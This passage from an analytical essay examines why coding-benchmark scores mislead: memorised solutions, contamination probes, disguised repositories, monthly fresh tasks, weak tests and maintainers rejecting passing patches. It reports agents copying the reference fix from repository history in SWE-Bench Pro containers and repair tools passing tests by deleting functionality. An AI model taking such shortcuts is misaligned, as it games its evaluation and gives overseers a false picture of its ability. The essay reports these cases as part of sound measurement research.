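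Keeping the model-written commits could bias the comparison in a different way. If Claude wrote both a change and its tests, the tests may depend on the names and structure that Claude tends to choose, which would give a later Claude model an advantage over other models. A team that records which model wrote each commit can at least score those commits separately and see whether the ranking changes.

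## Knowledge cutoffs and solutions the model has already seen

One task in SWE-bench Verified replays the change that added a parameter named `edit_only` to Django in version 4.1. The withheld tests use the parameter by name, but the task statement does not explicitly ask for it. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 on this task, the model's written reasoning contained a mention of `edit_only`, a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2, and a note that the code in the container might be older. The model then implemented the feature in anticipation of hidden tests for it.

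A programmer working on Django before version 4.1 could not have known the name, so GPT-5.2's knowledge of it casts doubt on the assumption that the answer was not in its training data. This problem is especially likely in replays of public code, because the issue, the discussion and the finished change were often online for years before the model's training began.

### Four ways of already having the answer

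Suppose `parse_duration` belongs to a popular open-source library, and a benchmark replays the commit that made it accept "2h". A model might reproduce the two edited lines word for word because the commit was in its training data. That memorization doesn't help a developer with a new bug, because nobody has written the fix yet.

A model's training data might instead include later versions of the library. If the current manual lists "2h" as a valid input and gives the exact error message for a bad one, a model trained on that manual can reproduce what the maintainers eventually built, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Training on later versions helps a team whose own program calls the library, but it helps the maintainers much less because their next version does not exist yet.

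Familiarity with a project can help a model even if it hasn't seen the specific solution. A model that has read the library's code many times may know which file handles durations and how the maintainers name things, so it finds the right place sooner. Experienced maintainers have the same advantage. A replay that rewards this familiarity is a fair test for someone who wants help with that library, but it is misleading for a company whose private code the model has never seen.

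The finished change may also remain in the test environment, as Databricks found with its own private code. Programmers often search a project's history to learn why a line is there, and it is sensible for an agent to do the same, but in real work the history does not contain the solution.

### OpenAI's contamination probe

In February 2026, OpenAI published the results of an automated search for contamination in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, statement, reference patch and tests, and it had 15 turns with each model to draw out what information it could about the task. It could reword its prompts, change the model's instructions and write the first words of the model's answer.

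After each turn, a judge model assessed how much information about the task the answer contained beyond what GPT-5 had supplied, and graded the contamination from none to strong. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strong cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed those that the company published. Every model reproduced some patches or details of task statements, but the published examples vary in strength.

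Gemini's output is the most convincing evidence that a model had already seen a solution. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini returned a close version of the issue's title and the change itself, down to the line numbers. The change altered a pattern for valid usernames so that a name could no longer end with a line break. It is hard to see how Gemini could have produced this without exposure to the commit or to a copy of the benchmark.

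Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The reference patch deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code before the change. GPT-5's question had also described what they did. The answer is good evidence that Claude was familiar with Astropy, but weaker evidence that it had an advantage in the replay, where any model could open the file and read the same lines.

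GPT-5.2 had memorised the wording of a Django fix but put it in the wrong place. The fix adds a two-line condition that avoids a needless database query when a username or password is missing. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference patch, but Django's developers put the condition after a step that lets a program supply, for example, an email address instead of a username. GPT-5.2 put it before that step, so every login of that kind would fail.

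OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, give rates from a similar exercise in which people questioned the models. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and recorded any details it added that they had not yet revealed. Every model they tested showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The weaker evidence included naming an affected file or function, which a model can sometimes guess.

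Neither exercise measures how much exposure raises a score, because a model may reproduce a memorized patch for a task it could have solved without it. As evidence that exposure helps, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible, including the one that needed `edit_only`.

Later scores also suggest that models have seen the solutions. As of September 2026, Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on new models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified and no longer runs that benchmark on new releases. Opus 5 therefore failed about 15 of the 500 tasks, but OpenAI's audit found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of about 82. Even if all 15 failures were among those, Opus 5 passed at least 67 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly. OpenAI may have been too pessimistic, since a model can sometimes guess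 a required name from a project's conventions, though a model trained on later versions of the project would not have to guess.

The same probe found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro much less often, and no model produced a complete patch word for word.

### Tests for memorised solutions

The results of interrogating a model depend on the questions asked. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, instead used fixed tests and compared the results across several sets of tasks. In one test, ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to name a file that the developers had changed, given the text of an issue and the name of the project but none of the code. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the scores in the paper's charts.

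| Source of the tasks | Tasks | File correct | File correct when the issue named no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, mostly from after SWE-bench, in the same projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised individual tasks and were biased towards the 12 SWE-bench projects. The drop from 67% to 50% within the same projects supports the first claim. The last two rows are evidence against a large bias towards the SWE-bench projects, because the models did about equally well on newer issues from those projects and on issues from other projects such as NumPy and pandas.

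Memorisation could explain the drop, but the newer issues may also have been harder to place. Most were created after SWE-bench was collected but not necessarily after the models' cutoffs, so some may have been in the training data too. They would still have appeared there less often than SWE-bench tasks, which people have copied and discussed widely.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions the developers had changed and asked a model to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on other projects.

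Most fixes leave the bulk of a function alone, so an answer that resembles the fixed version usually resembles the faulty one too. The researchers therefore also calculated

$$\Delta = \text{overlap}(\text{answer}, \text{fixed code}) - \text{overlap}(\text{answer}, \text{faulty code})$$

which is positive if the answer is closer to the fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' answers were closer to the fixed code. On the newer issues, six of the eight models in this test wrote code closer to the faulty version. That is what one would expect if each model had learned whichever version was in its training data. But the current version of a library contains all its past fixes, so a model could get a positive result simply by having read the library, without ever seeing the commit or the benchmark.

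The third test gave a model only the code that comes before the edited lines and asked it to continue. o3-mini reproduced at least one of the developers' edited passages exactly in 11.7% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. These figures are harder to interpret because Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, where many changes are short enough for a model to match without having seen them.

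### Comparing commits before and after a cutoff

A more direct way to measure the effect on scores is to replay commits from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff and check whether the model succeeds less often on the later ones. The FFmpeg comparison by Chong and colleagues did this with 75 commits, too few to detect a moderate effect. A larger sample would not fix several other problems with this method.

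Newer commits may be harder or easier than older ones. Scores on SWE-rebench, which collects new tasks every month, can change substantially from one month to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 51.7% of the benchmark's 48 tasks for January 2026, according to AI-Radar, a news site, and 65.3% of the 57 tasks in the February results. GLM-5's score rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. Differences in the tasks or in the test procedure probably account for most of these gains. When comparing scores before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, a change of that size could look like contamination or hide real contamination.

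Knowledge cutoffs are also imprecise. OpenAI has given different dates for different versions of GPT-4o, and the last months before any cutoff are probably underrepresented in the training data, because people have had less time to copy and discuss recent code. Developers then train models further on programming tasks, which can be newer than the stated cutoff. *SWE-rebench* released more than 21,000 tasks partly for such training, including the 294 tasks in its original benchmark.

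A recent, well-documented cutoff makes exposure easier to rule out but leaves few commits to test the model on. Even a project that merges changes daily may have only a few dozen suitable ones from the past two months.

A second model with a later cutoff can correct for changes in difficulty. Suppose model A's training data ends in June 2025 and model B's ends in January 2026. Both models attempt one set of commits from before June 2025, which both may have seen, and another from the months in between, which only B may have seen. The figures here are invented:

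| | Before June 2025 | June 2025 to January 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Model B | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

Model B may have seen both sets, so its fall of 8 points suggests that the newer commits are harder. If they are harder for A by the same amount, the remaining 7 points are the advantage A got from exposure to the older ones:

$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}) - (B_{\text{old}} - B_{\text{new}}) = 15 - 8 = 7$$

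Economists call this method difference in differences, and often use it to estimate the effect of a policy that applied in one place but not in another. It assumes that, without contamination, the newer commits would lower both models' scores by the same number of points, even if one model is better than the other. That assumption is doubtful if B solves nearly everything, since harder commits would then barely lower its score. B may also have seen fewer copies of the newer commits than of the older ones. In that case, part of the fall in its score comes from reduced exposure, and the estimate of 7 points is too low. Using several models with similar scores on each side of the cutoff makes both problems less likely to distort the result.

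The method needs many commits because it combines the errors of four scores. With 200 commits in each period and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results on the same commit, the 95% margin would be about 9.5 points, so the 7-point effect could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 7 points would take about 370 commits from each period, more than most projects can supply from the months between two cutoffs.

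### Disguising a familiar repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison using one model and two versions of each repository, the original and a disguised one. For the disguised version, they reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` wherever it appeared. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

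| Model | Tasks | Resolved, original | Resolved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 300 with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 created after its release | 17.3% | 17.3% |

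Renaming caused most of the drop in score. In the three models that the researchers tested on each change separately, renaming alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2 points.

Unhelpful names would slow down a programmer in any project, so a fall in the score does not by itself imply memorisation. The last row helps distinguish the two explanations. GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 points on the old tasks and none on the new ones, a difference in differences of 11.2 points. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder.

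The resolved rate alone can't establish this because the new tasks are too few and too difficult. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 19 of the 110. It lost about a quarter of its successes on the old tasks when they were disguised, and the same proportion here would be 4 or 5 tasks, or about 4 percentage points. If the original and disguised versions gave different results on a tenth of the new tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points, so a loss of that size could go undetected.

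The number of actions is better evidence, because every task contributes to it whether or not the model succeeds. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more actions on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones. About four-fifths of the extra actions on the old tasks were for finding and reading code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch. Much of what the models had lost was familiarity with the project's code, and a model that had only memorised patches would not show this pattern so clearly. The loss matters to a company with private code, because the model starts without that familiarity, but someone who wants help with Django would benefit from it.

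### Benchmarks with new tasks every month

The other approach is to keep replacing the tasks with newer ones. In 2025, *SWE-rebench* started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories. It kept the merged ones that resolved a single issue, edited between 1 and 15 files and included tests, which left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's installation files, wrote the setup steps and corrected them when they failed. This produced a working setup for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. Running the tests before and after each fix narrowed the set to 21,336 tasks.

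The leaderboard marks any score that includes tasks dated before the model's release. This rule is cautious because training data usually ends months before release. Andriushchenko (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, reports that the leaderboard set had grown to 860 tasks, grouped by month, by June 2026. Every model attempts each task five times.

The first results show how scores and rankings compared with those on SWE-bench Verified. Seven open-weight models all did worse on tasks from March and April 2025:

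| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The models ranked in nearly the same order, with two pairs of neighbours swapping places (rank correlation 0.93). The lower scores on SWE-rebench are weak evidence of contamination, because SWE-rebench relied on automatic checks, while people had screened SWE-bench Verified.

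Comparing the two DeepSeek versions is more informative. The newer one led by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed by 0.6 on the fresh tasks, a swing of 5.1 points. More exposure to SWE-bench in its training could explain this, as could tuning for similar tasks. It could also be chance, because the set of fresh tasks was small.

In the February 2026 results, the top six models scored between 60.9% and 65.3%. With 57 tasks, the 95% margin on each score is around 12 points, so the order of those six means little. In earlier results on the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored slightly higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 57.6% to 56.5%. The leaderboard's maintainers point out that the two models were in the same order in Google's own results on SWE-bench Verified.

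*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from issues opened since January 2024. An agent builds a separate container for each task. The container can install only library versions that existed on the date of the commit, so that old code doesn't fail with newer libraries. In June 2025, the SWE-bench-Live website announced 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, with monthly updates to follow.

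The best combination in the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness, resolved 19.25% of the tasks, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under identical settings. Zhang, He and colleagues suspected that developers had overfitted agents to SWE-bench by adapting them too closely to its tasks and projects. To check, they separated the 216 new tasks that came from SWE-bench's own projects. The agent resolved 23.0% of these and 18.9% of the rest, although the SWE-bench projects were larger. The difference has a 95% interval from about −2 to 10 percentage points, so it may be due to chance.

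Even at face value, familiarity with those projects explains little of the gap, because the agent still did much worse on their new issues than their old ones. The rest could come from memorised tasks, the screening of SWE-bench Verified, or the size of the changes. The average reference patch in SWE-bench-Live has 103 lines, about three times the SWE-bench average.

The dates of the issues suggest that memorisation is mostly a problem with well-known benchmarks. The agent's success rate stayed fairly steady from early 2024 to early 2025, and in the last of those quarters it recovered from a slight dip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data probably included many of the earliest fixes and few or none of the latest. If a commit's mere presence in the training data gave a large advantage, the success rate should have fallen towards the end. SWE-bench tasks are different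 because people have copied them, discussed them and trained models on them many times.

When a benchmark uses fresh tasks, scores from different months are not comparable, as the jump in scores between January and February 2026 shows, so the maintainers have to run every model again on each new set. Each set also starts to lose its protection against contamination as soon as they publish it.

### Answers left in the test environment

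Choosing recent commits does not help if the agent can look up the solution during the test. The containers for SWE-Bench Pro originally included each project's complete history, which contained the reference patch. Datacurve, the startup behind DeepSWE, reported in May 2026 that some agents had found the patch there.

Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and a language model reviewed the results. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the finished fix in more than 12% of their reviewed runs. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix in around 1% of reviewed runs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

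These figures are rough because they come from only about 90 runs per model. Twelve per cent of 90 is 11 runs, which has a 95% margin of about 7 points even ignoring that each task appears three times. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, gives the same 25% and 18% as rates of attempts to recover a patch from the history. VentureBeat's version is more consistent, because 11 runs would be 25% of 44 passes or 18% of about 61, and both are plausible totals for 90 runs. Datacurve also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it produces training data for coding models and offers DeepSWE as the better benchmark.

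Opus 4.6 might have solved many of those tasks without the patch, so its true score was not necessarily a quarter lower. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found the same leak and closed it in its own copy of the benchmark. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The harnesses differed, and Anthropic may already have closed the leak in its own tests, so this comparison can't measure the leak's effect. But it gives no sign that Opus 4.6's reported score depended on the leak.

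In June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents and, according to Shi, replaced it with DeepSWE. The leak may not have been the reason, because Shi also criticises SWE-Bench Pro for closely bunched scores and for tests that require a particular implementation.

The standard remedy, which Epoch AI uses, is to remove the later history and block network access so that the agent can't fetch the current version of the project. Epoch AI keeps the earlier history, so the agent can still look up why programmers wrote the code as they did. CAIS and version 1.1 of DeepSWE leave a single commit, which is easier to check but removes information that a programmer would normally have.

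CAIS blocks access to GitHub but not to the whole internet. It warns that stronger models may find ways around its fixes and that other copies of the benchmark may still have the leak. Two published scores on SWE-Bench Pro can therefore come from environments with different protection. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. For leaks through the environment, the most useful check is to read the records of successful runs, since a copied patch also passes the tests.

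## Tests that accept wrong or unmergeable code

A patch that an agent wrote without copying can also pass the tests and still be wrong. How often this happens depends on test adequacy, which is how well the tests distinguish correct changes from incorrect ones. In the study by Chong and colleagues, at least 56% of GPT-4o's passing changes were wrong. SWE-bench should let fewer wrong patches through because every task has a fail-to-pass test.

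### Line coverage and mutation score

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Suppose `parse_duration` now looks like this:

```
def parse_duration(text):
    hours, minutes = 0, 0
    if "h" in text:
        hours, text = text.split("h")
    if text:
        minutes = text.rstrip("m")
    return int(hours) * 3600 + int(minutes) * 60
```

The project still has its two tests, which check that "2h" gives 7200 and "1h30m" gives 5400. The "1h30m" test alone runs every line, so coverage is 100%. Suppose a model simplifies the function by removing the condition `if "h" in text`, so that the split always happens. Both tests still pass because both inputs contain an "h", but a user who types "45m" gets an error.

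Coverage shows that a line ran, not that a test would fail if the line were wrong. Mutation testing checks this directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If M is the number of mutants, K the number that make at least one test fail, and E the number that behave exactly like the original despite the edit, then

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E}$$

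Three of four mutants of `parse_duration` make a test fail: changing 3600 to 3601, changing the plus sign to a minus, and replacing `if text` with `if True`. The fourth, which replaces `if "h" in text` with `if True`, passes every test. The mutation score is therefore 75%, and the surviving mutant shows that the suite needs a test with an input that has no hours.

E is difficult to count because no program can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, as Schesch and Ernst (2026) point out in *Merge-Bench*. Some benchmarks use a cruder check. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asks agents to write tests, then replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing and requires the tests to fail. The two tests for `parse_duration` would meet that requirement and still miss "45m".

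Mutants are also small edits to a known solution, while a model may solve the problem in a completely different way and make different mistakes. Running a test suite on agent-written patches is a more direct measure. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 82,579 such patches for 619 tasks and scores a suite on whether it reproduces the issue, accepts the correct patches and rejects the incorrect ones.

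### Why developers' tests are weak graders

A developer who fixes a bug writes a test to show that her patch works and to stop the bug from coming back. She has little reason to test for mistakes she didn't make, and her colleagues will read the diff anyway. A replay uses the same test to judge patches by other programmers or models, without anyone reading those patches.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting weaknesses into two kinds. A coverage gap is code that a patch affects but no test runs. A semantic blind spot is code that the tests run without checking everything it should do.

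Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example of a test that missed a bug in a patch for Seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The issue was a request for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data, and the developers' test used data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if their lengths differed. It passed the test but failed whenever only x had a gap.

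Researchers in automatic program repair had the same problem a decade earlier. GenProg, an early repair tool, used an evolutionary search to vary a program until its tests passed. According to Schesch and Ernst, its patches usually succeeded by deleting functionality or tests, or by fitting the tests' specific inputs. For instance, if a program crashes while saving a file, removing the saving code stops the crash.

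Such patches are called overfitted, and they were very common. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite a 2015 study that found most passing patches equivalent to a single deletion. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, also from 2015, describes an inspection of 84 passing patches for Defects4J bugs, in which only 11 were judged correct.

Those tools could run the tests any number of times during the search, whereas a replay withholds the new tests. A wrong patch passes a replay only if the tests happen not to check the behavior it gets wrong. False accepts should therefore be much rarer in SWE-bench than for GenProg, and the studies below suggest that they are.

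### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

The simplest improvement is to run all of the project's existing tests, which SWE-bench does not do. Wang and colleagues ran every test file on 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of code style and repeated any disputed test 20 times on the reference patch to rule out flaky ones. They found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data so that Django's own decoding function could not read it.

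Both 2025 studies also used language models to write new tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where in the project each new test belonged and then write it. They ran each new test on the agent's patch and on the reference patch. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the test and both patches to decide whether the original tests had a gap. This manual check is the main safeguard against rejecting valid patches that differ from the reference.

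Researchers found 26 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 wrong patches that had passed them. The benchmark's software had also parsed some test logs incorrectly, which let 79 wrong patches through. In one Django log, a test's result ran onto a second line, and the software recorded a comment about an old bug as the test's name. Some patches belong to both groups, so the total is 169.

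Wang and colleagues built a similar tool, PatchDiff, which prompts a model to write a test that passes on one patch and fails on the other. The tests may target only functions that the project's own tests already call, because developers usually have definite expectations about how those functions behave. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the 877 patches.

A patch that differs can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. One of the wrong patches was meant to stop SymPy from raising a false error about imaginary coordinates when evaluation was switched off. The agent disabled the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

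The researchers could not decide about the other 51 because the issues were not specific enough. In one case, a Matplotlib figure lost the link to its drawing surface when a program saved and reloaded the figure, and the issue did not mention whether the link should survive.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, based on the 22 clear cases and the failures on existing tests. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. The lower figure is the better estimate of clear errors, but the estimate varies widely with what one counts as a requirement.

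*SWE-ABS* adapts mutation testing to the problem. GPT-5 first writes extra tests from the issue and the reference patch. A program then traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests that run any of those lines not yet covered. GPT-5 next writes mutants of the reference patch, each with a plausible mistake that the original tests miss. A majority of three model judgements decides whether a mutant behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it.

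In the same procedure, if a mutant that behaves like the reference patch fails a test, the test is too strict and GPT-5 loosens it. GPT-5 also removes checks on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. The researchers then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and, in 53 of them, corrected tests that still required something specific to the developers' solution.

| Study and method | Passing patches checked | Judged wrong | Average fall in resolved rate |
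|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all existing tests | 877 from 3 agents | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Wang and colleagues, with PatchDiff and inspection | 877 from 3 agents | about 11% | 6.4 points |
| *UTBoost*, new tests and corrected log reading | those of 45 agents | 169 patches | about 0.8 points |
| *SWE-ABS*, new tests and mutants | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The 0.8-point figure for *UTBoost* is its 169 wrong patches divided by the product of 45 agents and 500 tasks. Wang and colleagues give their own estimate as 6.2 points in one place and 6.4 in another.

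The estimates differ mainly because the tests differ. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran both the *UTBoost* tests and their own on their newer set of 11,041 patches. The *UTBoost* tests rejected only 105 patches, while their own rejected 2,184. *UTBoost* counted a patch as wrong only after people had confirmed a gap in the original tests, so it missed many errors. *SWE-ABS* probably overcounts errors by treating some undecided cases as wrong.

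One of its own examples is open to this objection. A Django issue was a request to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable, whose value must be text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. The new tests reject 25 patches that don't, because those patches fail when the password is a number. A careful programmer might add the conversion, but the researchers' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

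Excluding the 53 tasks with over-strict tests reduces the average fall from 14.6 to 11.2 points, which is still large. A sample of 100 rejected patches suggests that most of this fall reflects real defects, since the researchers attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

Most of the gain came from asking GPT-5 for more tests. These initial tests rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests to increase coverage raised the number to 198, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. Increasing coverage contributed little because most of the wrong patches failed in code the tests already ran, on inputs the tests had not tried.

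Better tests also changed the rankings. With *UTBoost*, 11 of 45 agents changed rank, and the top two, previously at 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%. With *SWE-ABS*, the leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, and the correlation between the old and new rankings of the 30 agents was 0.82. The original top five were within 2.4 points of one another, so almost any change to the tests could have reordered them. It matters more that scores fell unevenly, by 16.6 points for the leader and 12.0 for the runner-up.

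Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the *SWE-ABS* method lowered resolved rates by an average of 16.5 points. The drop would be smaller on the full benchmark, because the researchers sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

### METR's study of maintainers' decisions

A project may not accept a patch even if it behaves correctly. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 model-written patches for the projects they work on. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, a documentation tool, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

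The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had already merged, and they accepted about 68% of these. Some of the disagreement with the earlier merge decisions is a matter of taste, and some may come from reviewing old changes by current standards.

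METR used this figure as a baseline. If m is the share of tasks on which maintainers accepted a model's patch and b is the share of human patches they accepted, the adjusted merge rate is

$$\frac{m}{b} = \frac{m}{0.68}$$

Merge rates were on average 34.9 points below test pass rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

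The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and METR did not include the uncertainty from this small sample in its margins of error. The true baseline could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are part of their projects' code. That would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

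The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was unusually strict.

Maintainers who rejected a patch gave one of three main reasons: it did not solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example verbose or written in a way that did not follow the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus's merge rate was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because many of the additional patches that passed had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

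METR does not conclude that the models could not produce acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agents respond to reviewers and work towards what the reviewers want. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints.

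Other features of the design favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers not to insist on new tests. The maintainers also did not have the automated checks they would normally see, though they knew the patches had passed tests.

The size of the gap is better established than its trend. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

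Later evidence comes from other benchmarks, not from a repeat of METR's experiment with newer models. The data company Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "tasteful" solve rate for its benchmark Senior SWE-Bench. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shared the highest rate, 34.7%. Opus 5 scores far higher on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between its scores does not measure how much of its passing code is unacceptable.

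Acceptance also depends on who decides. A team whose developers merge their own pull requests, as most in Hua's study did, may accept code that a scikit-learn maintainer would send back.

### Which faults better tests could catch

Tests could have caught many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected for wrong behaviour. If a patch gives the wrong result for some input, a test will expose the error as long as somebody thinks to test that input. If a patch breaks another feature, running the project's full test suite may catch the problem, as it did for 68 of the patches that Wang and colleagues checked.

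Some requests from reviewers can also become tests. For *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took comments from real code reviews and kept those that a program could check. They applied each requirement to a suitable place in another project, where they introduced a bug for the model to fix. In one task, the pandas library should raise an error when a user exports an unsupported type of data. An ordinary test checks for the error, and a separate test checks that the error message names the type.

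Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the ordinary tests, and 221 of these (34%) broke the review requirement, even though the models had been given it in writing. He and colleagues kept a task only if they could construct a natural-looking repair that fixed the bug but broke the requirement. Such failures are therefore especially likely on these tasks, and the 34% is not an estimate of how often reviewers would reject ordinary patches.

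Their selection also shows the limits of testing, since they discarded requests about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any too vague to verify. Projects already use linters, programs that check code against style rules, for some of these. Someone usually has to read the code to judge whether a function is easy to understand or belongs in a particular file.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of poor-quality code that behaves correctly. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

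Maintainers of 36 open-source projects designed FrontierCode's 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. They list the faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and a patch with any of these faults scores zero. Tests check the patch's behaviour, and a language model judges its style against written criteria. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change.

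In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The scores reflect both wrong behaviour and poor quality, without separating the two. Cognition, which developed the benchmark, sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private.

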